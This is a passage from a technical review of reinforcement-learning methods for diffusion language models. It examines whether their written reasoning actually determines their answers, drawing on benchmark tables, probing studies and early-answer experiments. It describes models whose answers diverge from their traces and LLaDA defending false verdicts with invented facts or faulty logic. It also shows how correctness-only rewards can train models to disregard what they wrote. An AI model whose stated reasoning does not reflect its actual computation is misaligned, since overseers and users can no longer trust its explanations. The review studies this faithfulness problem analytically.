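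ATPO puts segment boundaries where the average entropy's rate of change is more than one standard deviation above its mean. It places any remaining boundaries at steps where the top two tokens are close. The method scores uncertain stretches in finer detail, but it doesn't identify which step led to success, because every segment gets the same advantage.

ATPO loses that detail in the calm stretches, because it scores the tokens between two boundaries without reference to one another. If the last 20 steps of a response are calm and contain no boundary, the update treats their 40 tokens as simultaneous, even though they could include both the final sum and the answer. An answer that follows easily from its trace would look calm, so ATPO may mask part of the trace when the answer follows from it most directly.

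This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. A hard question can cause both high uncertainty and a wrong answer, so the correlation doesn't show that the decisive reasoning happens when uncertainty peaks. ATPO's best result on GSM8K is 82.9%, compared with 81.9% for diffu-GRPO and 85.0% for d2, the method ATPO modifies. Chen and colleagues copied the competing scores from the original papers, and d2's generation settings are unknown, so the comparison also can't isolate the effect of moving the boundaries.

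### DCoLT and the sequence of drafts

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*, treat the whole series of drafts as the model's reasoning. They call it a Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought, or DCoLT, by analogy with "lateral thinking", in which ideas don't arrive in a logical sequence. For mathematics, one round of training on LLaDA works as follows:

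1. The model writes 16 responses to a question, and the program keeps every draft.
2. A response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Tags and layout earn nothing.
3. The program converts the rewards into advantages, as in GRPO.
4. For each denoising step, the method computes the probability of the change that the model made, given the draft before it. A positive advantage makes that change more likely, and a negative one less likely.
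5. The gradients from all the steps add up before the weights change.

DCoLT does not merge steps. In the main LLaDA experiments, the model fills 256 positions, one per step, so the update scores the answer on exactly the draft that the sampler used. DCoLT matches training to use more closely than any other method here.

DCoLT also trains the order in which tokens are revealed. It adds a one-layer transformer module that uses LLaDA's hidden states to score each masked position. The sampler draws positions one at a time without replacement, favouring high scores, according to the Plackett–Luce model. The probability of a step is the probability of choosing those positions multiplied by the probability of the tokens placed there.

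Huang and colleagues tested what the order contributes by freezing LLaDA's own weights and training only the added module. Accuracy on GSM8K with 64 denoising steps rose from 47.3% to 69.2%, compared with 81.1% when both parts were trained. Freezing LLaDA kept its token predictions for any given draft the same, so the gain must come from the different drafts it received. This is causal evidence that the content of the drafts affects the answer.

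It is weaker evidence about reasoning because a better order could raise accuracy just by assigning different steps to tokens that are likely to clash. Filling 256 positions in 64 steps means generating four tokens per step.

The reward places no condition on the drafts, which can be ungrammatical or incomplete. In the responses that Huang and colleagues print, numbers, units and names tend to appear early, and words such as "of" and "the" later. The model might therefore do the useful computation while the draft is only scattered numbers, then write the sentences that seem to explain it.

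A revealed token stays, so every token in a draft is also in the finished text. But a reader of that text can't tell which other words were there when the network used a number. If 120 appears at step 20 and "minutes in total" at step 50, the network used the 120 before the words explaining it were there. The hidden representations at masked positions can also carry information that never appears as text, and so can the pattern of filled and empty positions, which DCoLT's training can shape.

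The main LLaDA experiments leave limited room for this because they use blocks of only eight tokens. An answer at position 200 would be the last token of its block, with 192 reasoning tokens already fixed and at most seven still masked. Across a full response, the model writes from left to right, as d1 does, but in smaller blocks.

Huang and colleagues' smaller model has more freedom. It is a version of SEDD, an earlier diffusion language model, with about 400 million parameters, and it writes its arithmetic as bare equations. In one question, a 200 GB download runs at 2 GB per minute, stops at 40%, loses 20 minutes to a restart and then starts over, so the total is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. Huang and colleagues print the model's provisional predictions at six points during generation. The predicted answer changes from 70 to 120 to 160, and each time it matches the result of the last equation.

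When the predicted answer first becomes 160, the first equation is still 100+40=80. It later changes to 2−40=60 and then to 100−40=60. The second equation changes from 200\*0.01=120 to 200\*0.6=120 and finally to 200/0.6=120, which is false because 200/0.6 is about 333. The model therefore predicted the correct answer before the first two equations reached their final form. The last equation, 120+40=160, may have led to the answer, or the model may have settled on both at the same time.

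After supervised training, SEDD filled easy and hard cells in 4×4 Sudoku at about the same times. After DCoLT, it filled the cells that follow directly from the given numbers first and the harder ones later. It often predicted the wrong digit for a hard cell at first, then corrected it as neighbouring cells filled in. DCoLT rewarded only the final grid, but the model learned to postpone predictions until it had more to base them on. This is an encouraging sign that such training can increase the use of intermediate results. In Sudoku, however, the intermediate results are part of the answer, so there is no separate reasoning trace for the model to ignore.

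Two LLaDA responses after DCoLT training suggest the opposite. The question asks for 4321 − 1234 in base 5, and the correct answer is 3032. Both responses make mistakes in the conversion. One works out 1202 but answers 3202, and the other works out 1042 but answers 3042. In the second response, the two numbers are more than eight tokens apart, so with blocks of eight tokens, the model had already fixed 1042 when it wrote 3042.

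In both responses, the answer replaces the leading 1 of the written result with a 3. The correct answer starts with 3, and subtracting the leading digits in the question, 4 − 1, also gives 3, so the digit may have come directly from the question. Two examples are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that a model's answer can differ from its written result even after training that scored its answers with the trace visible.

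### The choice of position as an action

DCoLT needs an extra module to train the unmasking order. Raajesh and colleagues train it using the probabilities the network already produces. They describe each denoising step as two actions by the model, which first chooses a token for every masked position and then chooses which positions to keep.

LLaDA's usual confidence rule is fixed and gives training no probability to adjust, so Raajesh and colleagues make the choice random. A position's chance of selection is proportional to exp(v/τ), where v measures the network's confidence in the token there and τ controls how random the choice is. As τ approaches zero, the rule turns back into ordinary confidence-based selection. The gradient for a response then has two parts:

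gradient = reward × Σ over steps [ gradient of log p(positions kept) + gradient of log p(tokens) ]

d2 uses only the token part. Raajesh and colleagues construct a small case in which the token part is zero along a direction that would raise the reward, so training on tokens alone would miss the improvement.

With both parts, LLaDA reached 87.1% on GSM8K at a length of 512 tokens. The paper's reimplementation of StepMerge, which lacks only the position part, reached 84.8%, and the untrained model reached 79.8%. Final accuracy varied by at most 0.2 points across three random seeds, so the lead over StepMerge is probably not noise. The lead was also larger when the model had more freedom to choose positions. At a length of 256 tokens, it was 2.6 points on GSM8K with blocks of 32 and 4.4 points with no blocks.

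For the answer token, the visible part of the trace is the same as in StepMerge. The new term concerns when the answer appears. It has no built-in preference for reasoning first, and training will favour early or late answers depending on when successful responses tend to reveal them. The term also depends on the network's confidence in its tokens, so rewarding an early answer makes the network more confident of that answer before it has written the reasoning.

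### Averaging over reveal orders

Su and colleagues start from the fact that the reward depends only on the finished text. If the model could have written the same response in several orders, the order it happened to take is an accident as far as the reward is concerned. Their method, FEROM, treats the order as a hidden variable and averages over it:

p(text) = Σ over orders p(text, order)

The gradient of log p(text) is then an average of the gradients for each order, weighted by that order's probability given the finished text. Su and colleagues prove that this averaging leaves the expected gradient unchanged and never increases the gradient's variance.

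A 32-token block can be unmasked in far too many orders to list, so FEROM follows only the most likely ones. It scores groups of tokens from a shared draft and sometimes branches to cover an alternative order. In the main GSM8K experiments, it runs the network on two drafts per block and scores about 16 tokens from each. It therefore scores an answer at position 200 with all 192 tokens of the earlier blocks visible, plus either none or about half of the answer's own block.

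The full formula also includes a gradient for the choice of positions, but Su and colleagues leave it out in practice. When they added it in a test on programming problems, training collapsed early, while training with token scores alone did not. Raajesh and colleagues, however, found that a similar term helped. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Raajesh and colleagues select positions by a smoother random rule and limit the token and position updates separately, while Su and colleagues' test used only two questions per update. It is still unclear whether training the choice of positions is generally stable.

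The two methods score almost the same on GSM8K at 256 tokens (85.9% for Raajesh and colleagues, 85.7% for FEROM), though their training settings differ. So a high score isn't enough to tell whether a method trained the order.

### One response in two orders

To illustrate the differences, suppose the flag answer is shortened to three tokens, "40", "/5" and "8", and the sampler reveals one per step. In this invented example, only two orders are possible. The sampler produces the text from left to right with probability 0.18, and with "8" first and then the calculation with probability 0.02. The left-to-right order therefore accounts for 90% of the times this text appears.

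The table shows the prediction of 8 that each method would train, without any merging of steps.

| Method | If the order was 40, /5, 8 | If the order was 8, 40, /5 |
|---|---|---|
| diffu-GRPO | 8 given a blank response | The same |
| Lower-bound estimators | A mixture: blank response (1/3), only 40 visible (1/6), only /5 visible (1/6), both visible (1/3) | The same |
| TraceRL, d2 | 8 given 40 and /5 | 8 given a blank response |
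| DCoLT, mask-aware gradients | 8 given 40 and /5, plus the choice to fill its position last | 8 given a blank response, plus the choice to fill its position first |
| FEROM | 90% 8 given 40 and /5, 10% 8 given a blank response | The same |

Merging steps into segments changes the entries for the trajectory-based methods. If the last two steps of the left-to-right order form one segment, the update scores "8" with only "40" visible. If all three steps form one segment, the input is a blank response, as in diffu-GRPO.

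Each prediction's effect on the network depends on its gradient as well as its weight in the table. The gradient for 8 is again 1 − p, where p is the network's current probability for 8. Suppose p is 0.10 when the response is blank, 0.30 when only 40 is visible, 0.15 when only /5 is visible, and 0.97 when both are visible. The lower-bound estimator's total gradient is then about 0.57, of which 0.30 comes from the blank response and 0.01 from the complete trace.

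FEROM gives the answer-first order a weight of 10%, but that order contributes 0.090 to the gradient on the answer, compared with 0.027 from the left-to-right order. TraceRL and DCoLT would show the same imbalance on average over many samples of this response. When the trace already makes the answer nearly certain, the model has little left to learn about reading the trace, so even occasional early answers can account for most of the training on the answer token.

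Block decoding matters as well as the estimator. If the answer falls in a later block than the reasoning, the model can't decode the answer before the reasoning, and trajectory-based scoring trains only the prediction of the answer conditioned on the reasoning.

### Whether the reward favours reading the trace

An objective can directly reward an answer's dependence on its trace only if it scores the answer on a draft that contains the trace. diffu-GRPO never does this. Lower-bound estimators score the answer with a random share of the trace visible, and they also train the trace's dependence on the answer. Trajectory-based methods score the answer with the trace visible whenever the model generated the reasoning first, except for any part of the trace that their merged steps mask.

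The reward, however, depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the model mistakenly writes "45/5" for the flag problem. A response that continues with 9 gets a negative advantage even though it used the trace properly, while one that ignores the trace and continues with the correct answer, 8, gets a positive advantage. Trajectory-based scoring then lowers the probability of 9 after "45/5" and raises that of 8, which trains the model to disregard what it wrote. A value model would make this worse, because if it had predicted a 10% chance of success after the mistake, the correct 8 would get an advantage of +0.9.

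The incentive reverses when the trace is sound but the direct path tends to give a wrong number. The response that follows the trace gets the reward, so training strengthens the use of the trace. When the trace and the direct path agree, the reward is the same whichever one the response follows.

By this reasoning, training favours whichever route is more often right on the training questions. That should be the trace when the model can't solve the problems without written steps, but it could well be the direct path when the model can mostly answer from the question and its traces contain careless errors. GRPO creates the same incentive in an autoregressive model, where the answer always comes after the trace and every update scores the answer with the full trace in context.

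## What benchmark gains show about the reasoning text

Benchmarks measure only whether answers are correct, much as d1's rewards do, so a higher score alone can't show whether the model used the trace to reach its answers. We can learn more from how the scores vary with task and response length, and from the sample traces that Zhao and colleagues print.

### Scores by task and length

Zhao and colleagues tested LLaDA as released, after supervised training, after diffu-GRPO, and after both stages. All reinforcement learning used 256-token responses, but they tested every model at 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The figures are percentages.

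| Task | Length | LLaDA | Supervised | diffu-GRPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | 68.7 | 66.5 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| | 256 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 81.1 |
| | 512 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| MATH-500 | 128 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 33.8 |
| | 256 | 32.4 | 32.6 | 37.2 | 38.6 |
| | 512 | 36.2 | 34.8 | 39.2 | 40.2 |
| Countdown | 128 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 33.2 | 34.8 |
| | 256 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
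| | 512 | 16.0 | 23.8 | 37.1 | 42.2 |
| Sudoku | 128 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 18.4 | 22.1 |
| | 256 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| | 512 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

diffu-GRPO improved on the original model in all 12 rows, while supervised training did so in only seven. Using both stages beat diffu-GRPO alone in 11 rows, though in five of them by a point or less.

For the full d1 recipe, Zhao and colleagues highlight gains over LLaDA of 3.9 points on GSM8K, 4.0 on MATH-500, 26.2 on Countdown and 10.0 on Sudoku. They suggest that LLaDA was already near its limit on mathematics and had more room to improve on the puzzles. The Countdown gain is measured at 512 tokens, the length at which LLaDA does worst and d1 does best. When each model uses its best length, the gain is 21.5 points.

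The Sudoku score appears to be the same as the reward, the share of empty cells filled correctly. Filling every empty cell with a random digit from 1 to 4 would score about 25%, more than any model in the table. The models must often have failed to produce a usable grid, so part of the Sudoku gain may come from learning to produce one.

Checkpoint selection also favours the reinforcement learning models. Zhao and colleagues tested them every 100 updates from update 600 and reported the best result, but tested the other two models only at the end. On Countdown, that means choosing the best of about 45 checkpoints on 256 puzzles, which could add a few points by luck, enough to explain much of a four-point gain but not a 20-point one.

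The gains were less consistent outside this table. On two programming benchmarks, diffu-GRPO raised the original model's accuracy by 1.2 to 5.8 points in five of six comparisons and lowered it by 3.0 points in the other. A single model trained on all four mathematics and puzzle tasks with diffu-GRPO alone scored 19.5% on Countdown at 256 tokens, the same as LLaDA before training.

Accuracy on both mathematics tasks rises with length for every version of the model, by about 7.1 points from 128 to 256 tokens and 2.5 points from 256 to 512. Accuracy on Sudoku falls with length for every version. On Countdown, accuracy falls with length for the original model, but the three trained versions are most accurate at 512 tokens.

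Training raises LLaDA's score on MATH-500, but the gain shrinks as the response gets longer, from 7.8 points at 128 tokens to 6.2 at 256 and 4.0 at 512. If training had mainly taught the model to make better use of long reasoning, the gain should have grown, so the higher scores are not clear evidence that the extra reasoning helps. The model may have learned to fit a solution into less space, or its longer responses may already have been close to the best it could do.

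### What changed in the traces

Zhao and colleagues saw no significant difference in quality between the traces of the trained and untrained models at 128 and 256 tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by six to eight points at these lengths, so either the traces improved in ways that are hard to see by reading them, or the gain came from something other than the traces.

The traces didn't get noticeably longer either. Zhao and colleagues counted the non-padding tokens in each response. The count grew with the allotted length but was about the same for all four versions on MATH-500, Countdown and Sudoku. Autoregressive models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer reasoning as reinforcement learning improved their scores, which is at least circumstantial evidence that the extra text was useful. There is no such evidence for d1, but its training responses were capped at 256 tokens, so it had little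 chance to learn to write more. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer and larger model whose outputs were nearly half as long after reinforcement learning as before.

At 512 tokens, Zhao and colleagues did see what they call "aha moments", where the model stops, questions its work and revises it. These appeared only in models that had received supervised training on worked solutions, which contain many such passages. Yet at that length, adding supervised training before diffu-GRPO raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH-500 (five problems).

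The self-correction in the printed samples does not correct any errors either. In one question, a bakery makes 60 loaves, sells two thirds in the morning, then sells half of what is left "equally in the afternoon and evening". It has 20 loaves left after the morning and sells 10 of them over the rest of the day, so it sells 5 in the afternoon. The supervised model works out 5, writes that "this seems incorrect", and changes its answer to 10. In another sample, d1 correctly finds that 7 of 20 puppies have spots, wrongly reports a mistake, repeats the same calculations and answers 35%.

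The bakery answers match the last result in each trace, including the 10 that replaced a 5. We would expect this if the model took its answer from the trace, but also if it was already going to answer 10 and wrote the correction to fit.

### The flag problem again

On the flag problem, the original model's 128-token trace swaps rows and stars, as described earlier, but still reaches the 40 remaining stars. Its last sentence gives the number of rows as "40/5", and the result, 8, appears only in the answer.

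The model therefore can't have copied the 8 from its reasoning. It may have calculated 8 from the "40/5" in the trace while predicting the answer, in which case the answer depended on the trace, or it may have worked out 8 from the question. The answer's position doesn't show which happened, because the printed text lacks its closing answer tag and so probably ran to the end of the 128 positions. In that case, "40/5" and "8" are close enough to fall in the same final block of 32, where the sampler can reveal them in either order.

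Zhao and colleagues also print a 512-token response to this question from each of the four models. The original model writes five numbered steps. The supervised model adds a check that 8 × 5 = 40, and the diffu-GRPO model gives a shorter account without the check. Because all four models answer 8 despite these differences, the example doesn't show what the added text contributed.

A benchmark score also counts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) therefore treats the correctness of the answer and the validity of the derivation as separate questions. Even a count of valid traces wouldn't measure how many of them drive the answers.

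### Longer responses also get more computation

d1 generates two tokens per step, so responses of 128, 256 and 512 tokens get 64, 128 and 256 steps. Each step processes every position in the response. Going from 128 to 512 tokens therefore quadruples both the number of steps and the number of positions processed at each step, which means 16 times as much processing of response positions. Any benefit from length could come from the extra text, the extra steps or the extra positions. In later work, Raajesh and colleagues also train with 256 tokens and 128 steps, and report results at the same three lengths.

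The problem affects comparisons between lengths but not the gain from training at any one length, since the original model and d1 both get 128 steps for 256 tokens.

LLaDA carries only the draft from one step to the next, and running it twice on the same draft gives the same predictions, so the extra steps can't let it reason outside the text. More steps help only because the model reveals fewer tokens at once and can base more of its predictions on tokens already in place. Those tokens may be reasoning, but they may also be layout or padding.

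Extra positions can help within a single denoising step, since masked positions also serve as latent tokens. *DPad* (2025) describes the masked positions after the current block as a scratchpad that the network uses when filling the block. A longer response starts with more of these positions, even if the model later fills them with padding.

Generation length is also a poor measure of how much the model writes. *Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction-tuned diffusion models can write less when the generation length is longer, because they end the response early and fill the rest with end-of-sequence tokens. d1's blocks partly protect against this by keeping the model from filling the end of the response first.

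Some evidence suggests that extra length does little for accuracy once the response has enough room. In *Streaming-dLLM* (2026), LLaDA without reinforcement learning scored 77.5% on GSM8K with 512 tokens, 77.6% with 1,024 and 76.8% with 2,048. More steps and positions evidently don't raise accuracy by themselves on these questions. The rise in accuracy from 128 to 256 tokens is harder to interpret because the shorter limit may cut solutions off.

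### Controls that would separate text from computation

One control varies the length while keeping the number of steps the same. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report results that allow this comparison in *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning*, though they ran the tests for another purpose. They retrained LLaDA with diffu-GRPO and with their own method, CJ-GRPO, which scores tokens on the drafts the sampler actually used.

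| Method and task | 128 tokens, 64 steps | 256 tokens, 64 steps | 256 tokens, 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| diffu-GRPO, GSM8K | 71.7 | 65.6 | 79.9 |
| diffu-GRPO, MATH-500 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 33.8 |
| diffu-GRPO, Countdown | 28.5 | 24.2 | 28.5 |
| diffu-GRPO, Sudoku | 22.7 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
| CJ-GRPO, GSM8K | 78.4 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| CJ-GRPO, MATH-500 | 33.2 | 33.4 | 38.0 |
| CJ-GRPO, Countdown | 61.3 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
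| CJ-GRPO, Sudoku | 54.1 | 47.9 | 57.8 |

For the diffu-GRPO model, doubling the response length without adding denoising steps lowered accuracy on all four tasks. On GSM8K, doubling the length improved accuracy only when the number of steps doubled too. The CJ-GRPO model, however, gained two points on GSM8K and Countdown from length alone.

Neither result isolates the effect of the reasoning text. With 64 steps for 256 positions, the model reveals four tokens at a time instead of two, so more of them conflict. Those conflicts could account for diffu-GRPO's entire loss, and CJ-GRPO may be less affected by them. No setting can avoid this problem completely, because the length and the number of steps together determine how many tokens appear per step. The block length also changed, from 64 to 128, and both are longer than d1's 32.

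Another control replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. Filler can greatly improve the accuracy of autoregressive models. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. In *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS*, Breckner and Schuster (2026) ran a similar test on diffusion models that had not received d1's kind of reinforcement learning. They asked the models for only the answers to addition problems, 4×4 Sudoku puzzles and questions about which objects are in which box. They added between 1 and 128 end-of-sequence tokens after the masks and kept the number of masks and steps the same.

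On Sudoku, LLaDA 1.5 gained about 10% as the number of added tokens rose from 1 to 128, and Dream gained about 3%. On the box questions, both improved sharply with the second token and only slightly after that. LLaDA2.0-mini hardly benefited, and with 128 added tokens it produced no meaningful output. Breckner and Schuster also replaced the network's internal representations of the padding tokens with those from a different question, which frequently made the model give the other question's answer. In the models that improved, the padding evidently contributed to the answers.

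This is a reason to be cautious about d1's gains with length, but Breckner and Schuster tested under different conditions. They turned off block decoding, so the network could use written padding from the first step, whereas with d1's blocks the positions after the current block are still masks. Their tasks were also simple enough to solve without written reasoning, which may not be true of MATH-500.

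The simplest control is to have the model give only its answer, without any reasoning text. No one seems to have published this test, or one that replaces the reasoning with filler, for a diffusion model trained by reinforcement learning to reason.

### What a gain in accuracy can establish

A gain at a fixed length and number of steps shows that training changed something that affects accuracy, but not necessarily the reasoning. Yang, Chen and colleagues raised LLaDA's Countdown score from 19.9% to 39.5% at 256 tokens without further training, by removing the blocks from decoding and making the sampler less likely to write end-of-sequence tokens early. Reinforcement learning produced a smaller gain, with their diffu-GRPO model scoring 28.5% under ordinary block decoding.

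Running the controls before and after training would be more informative. Suppose accuracy with reasoning rises from 77% to 80%. If answer-only accuracy rises from 40% to 43%, a stronger direct path could account for the whole gain. If it stays at 40%, and accuracy with filler doesn't rise either, the gain probably depends on the written reasoning. Even then, the answer might not follow from the reasoning, since the model might be responding to a familiar layout or to numbers copied from the question. Only editing the reasoning, such as changing the 40 in the flag trace, could show that it does.

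## When the answer becomes predictable during denoising

The sampler discards most of the network's predictions at each denoising step, but a researcher can save the predictions for the answer to see what the model would have answered at that step. If the right answer appears long before the reasoning is complete, the rest of the reasoning may seem to contribute nothing to it. Several studies have found such early answers in LLaDA and Dream, though how early they appear depends heavily on the decoding rule and on which responses are counted.

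### Reading the answer at each step

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After each denoising step, they recorded the most probable token at every position and noted when these tokens first matched the known answer in each response. They report that up to 97% of GSM8K cases and 99% of MMLU cases can be decoded correctly with half the steps, and they call this early answer convergence.

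These are percentages of the responses that ended up correct, not of all questions. The 97% also comes from only one of the settings they tried on GSM8K:

| How the sampler revealed tokens | Cue | Answer readable by 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By confidence, in blocks of 32 | None | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| By confidence, in blocks of 32 | "Answer:" | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| At random, in one block of 256 | None | 88.5% | 97.2% |

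In the first row, whose setting is closest to d1's decoding, about three quarters of the eventually correct answers could not yet be predicted halfway through denoising.

Much of the jump to 97.2% probably comes from how random revealing interacts with the count. A random schedule can write the answer at any step, so by halfway a one-token answer is already in place in about half of all responses. It can't change after that, and only correct responses count, so all of these match the correct answer automatically. The schedule also removes slow cases. Suppose the network's prediction for some question becomes right only 80% of the way through. Under random revealing, the sampler has an 80% chance of writing a wrong answer before then, which drops the response from the count. With blocks of 32 and the answer near the end, the sampler writes the answer later, and the same question counts as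 a late convergence. Some responses do seem to drop out this way. In a separate test with 128 tokens, LLaDA scored 63.8% on GSM8K with random revealing and 71.3% with the confidence rule.

The cue has a different effect, which is to fix the answer's position. It sits near the end of the response from the first step, followed by blanks for the answer, so the network doesn't have to predict where the answer will go. The network could evidently predict many answers before their position in the text would otherwise have been fixed. But the cue may also change the computation by pushing the network to produce an answer before the reasoning exists, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

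A first match is also a lenient test, because the prediction may change afterwards. It is especially lenient for multiple choice, where a model switching between four letters would soon land on the right one by chance.

### Stopping early with Prophet

Li and colleagues turned the observation into a decoding method called Prophet, which needs no training. It works as follows:

1. At each step, Prophet takes the network's raw scores (logits) at every position in the answer region and subtracts the second-highest from the highest.
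2. It averages these gaps over the answer region.
3. If the average reaches a threshold, it fills every remaining blank with the network's favourite token and stops. Otherwise decoding continues as usual.

On GSM8K, the threshold for the gap is 8.0 in the first third of the steps, 5.0 in the second and 3.5 in the last. A gap of g means the most probable candidate is e^g times as probable as the second, so the required odds fall from about 3,000 to 1 in the first third to about 33 to 1 in the last.

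Prophet cut steps the most for Dream-7B on Sudoku, by a factor of 3.4, with accuracy unchanged at 89.0%. But the Sudoku responses were only 24 tokens long, which leaves little or no room for reasoning that Prophet could skip. On GSM8K, with 256-token responses, it cut steps by a factor of 1.63 for LLaDA and 1.71 for Dream. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the factors were 1.20 and 1.44.

Prophet is better evidence than the first-match count because it commits to the early prediction, so wrong predictions lower its accuracy. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K was 77.9% with Prophet and 77.1% without, so on average the skipped steps did not improve accuracy. However, Prophet stopped at about step 160 of 256. At one token per step, the first five of eight blocks were complete by then, and they may well have contained the whole solution.

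Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried a similar rule. They reserved a block for the answer, added up the entropy of the predictions at its positions, and stopped when the total fell below a threshold. The sum is never lower than the entropy of the answer as a whole, so the rule errs towards continuing. When LLaDA revealed one token at a time, early stopping made it 1.3 times as fast on GSM8K and lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6%. Dream became only 1.1 times as fast, and its accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The small part of the text or computation that Dream skipped seems to have affected some of its answers.

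### Right answers that later disappear

A correct early prediction can also change before the final step. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that LLaDA, using 128 tokens and 64 steps, finished with the correct answer on 68.5% of GSM8K questions but predicted it at some step on 80.5%. In one example, the model predicted the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but finished with 2 at step 64. The gap was much smaller with 512 tokens, at 78.2% against 80.3%.

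This is some evidence that the text affects the answer. LLaDA's predictions change only when the draft changes, so the tokens the sampler revealed in between must have shifted the answer, though not necessarily through their meaning.

Li and colleagues found that wrong answers usually last changed in the final 20% of the steps. Early convergence therefore seems to indicate questions the model can already handle, while on the others the predicted answer keeps changing in response to the draft until late in denoising.

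### Early verdicts in fact-checking

In mathematics, it is hard to tell whether an early answer is a lucky guess or a finished computation. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, studied a simpler task. LLaDA-8B was given a factual claim with the relevant evidence, and it generated a true-or-false verdict and a short justification. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims checked by people. Each response was 64 tokens long, with about 48 for the justification, and the sampler revealed one token per step.

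LLaDA settled on the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Devasier then kept the verdict masked until the sampler had revealed a set share of the other tokens:

| Share revealed before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first 10 to 16 tokens were mostly formatting, which may be why a delay of 25% did no harm. After that, the model often reached the correct verdict early, then reversed it as the justification grew. Devasier calls this refinement drift and concludes that longer deliberation can let errors in the justification weaken an accurate early verdict.

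The drop is worse than it looks, because a model that always answered "false" would do about as well as LLaDA did with the longest delay. Devasier's accuracies for true and false claims in a later test imply that about 71% of the claims were false.

In the first part of the later test, Devasier fixed the wrong verdict in place and had LLaDA write a justification around it. Another language model classified 44% of these justifications as contradicting the verdict and supporting the correct one. The other 56% defended the wrong verdict, mostly through faulty logic or invented facts. In the second part, Devasier removed the verdict, masked words such as "true" and "unsupported" in the justification, and had LLaDA predict the verdict again.

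Accuracy was 57.3% with these justifications and 97.1% with justifications written by people. If the verdict had always followed the flawed text, accuracy would have been about 44%, so the model probably used the evidence in the prompt in some cases. But the claim and evidence were the same throughout, and changing the justification changed many verdicts, broadly in the direction the text supported.

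LLaDA's verdict can therefore depend on a justification, although the model normally doesn't wait for one, and here waiting made the verdicts worse.

It is unclear how far this applies to mathematics. A model given the evidence may be able to reach a yes-or-no verdict without writing any steps, whereas Devasier points out that the intermediate steps of a hard mathematics problem are logical prerequisites for its answer. The delay also forced the model to write the justification without a verdict to build on, which may have made the justification worse than usual.

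### Probing the hidden states

The network's internal activations may also contain information about the answer that its predicted tokens don't show. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. The probes in the next two studies mainly predict whether the response will be correct, rather than what the answer will be.

In *Fast & Faithful*, Aggarwal, Pathak and Gadde probed LLaDA-8B's last layer at each of 64 steps on GSM8K. The probe's accuracy averaged 63.9% over the first half of the steps and reached 83.5% at the last step. They compared this with a chance level of 50% and concluded that information about correctness emerges early.

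But LLaDA got only 39.7% of the questions right in their set-up, so always guessing "wrong" would have been correct 60.3% of the time. They don't describe balancing the classes. If they didn't balance them, the probe's early accuracy was less than 4 points above that baseline, and its final accuracy was 23 points above it. For a faster version of the model, which reuses stored activations between steps and got 36.8% of the questions right, the early margin was 1 point. If they did balance the classes, the right baseline would be 50% and the early signal would be much stronger.

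Aggarwal and colleagues also trained probes to predict the numerical answer itself. At every step, these did worse than always guessing the average answer, so they provide no evidence that the network stores an answer early. The probes can detect only linear relationships, so they could have missed an answer encoded in a more complex way. The researchers plan to alter intermediate states and check whether the output changes, but they haven't done this yet. Without that test, their results don't support their suggestion that the denoising process has "causal coherence".

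A more careful study, *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models* (Chiu and Liu, 2026), a student workshop paper at the ACL conference, probed LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B at seven points in a 128-step denoising process, in every layer and in four regions of the response. It scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct response above a random incorrect one. This avoids the baseline problem because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 however many responses are correct.

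They also trained probes on shuffled labels, which contain nothing to learn. These scored 0.53 to 0.58, slightly above 0.5 because Chiu and Liu picked the best of many layers and regions. The real probes did clearly better. The table gives their scores for LLaDA, next to a probe that read only the question, through an autoregressive model (Qwen-2.5-7B), and predicted the diffusion model's success:

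| Task | First step, response blank | Best step | Qwen, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The first and last columns are nearly the same. A different model, which never saw LLaDA's response, predicted LLaDA's success about as well as LLaDA's own first step did. As Chiu and Liu conclude, the early signal mostly reflects how hard the question is. On a task that required output in the JSON data format, they also used the probe at step 1 to pick the most promising of five attempts at each question. Accuracy did not change, so although the probe could detect how hard a question was, it could not identify the better attempts at it.

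The rise of about 0.08 during denoising is more relevant to reasoning, since the draft fills with text over the same steps. The rise remained on all three tasks after a control for response length, although LLaDA's best score on GSM8K fell from 0.79 to 0.75. The network may be using the new text to work out the answer, or the probe may be detecting whether the text looks like a good solution. The signal also had no clear location in the response, since averaging the activations over the whole response worked about as well as keeping the four regions separate. There is therefore no sign that the network stores the answer at the answer's position before writing it.

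Chiu and Liu say that this build-up is unique to diffusion models, but they probed Qwen only at the end of the question, before it had written anything. A fair comparison would probe it partway through its response.

### From early predictability to cause

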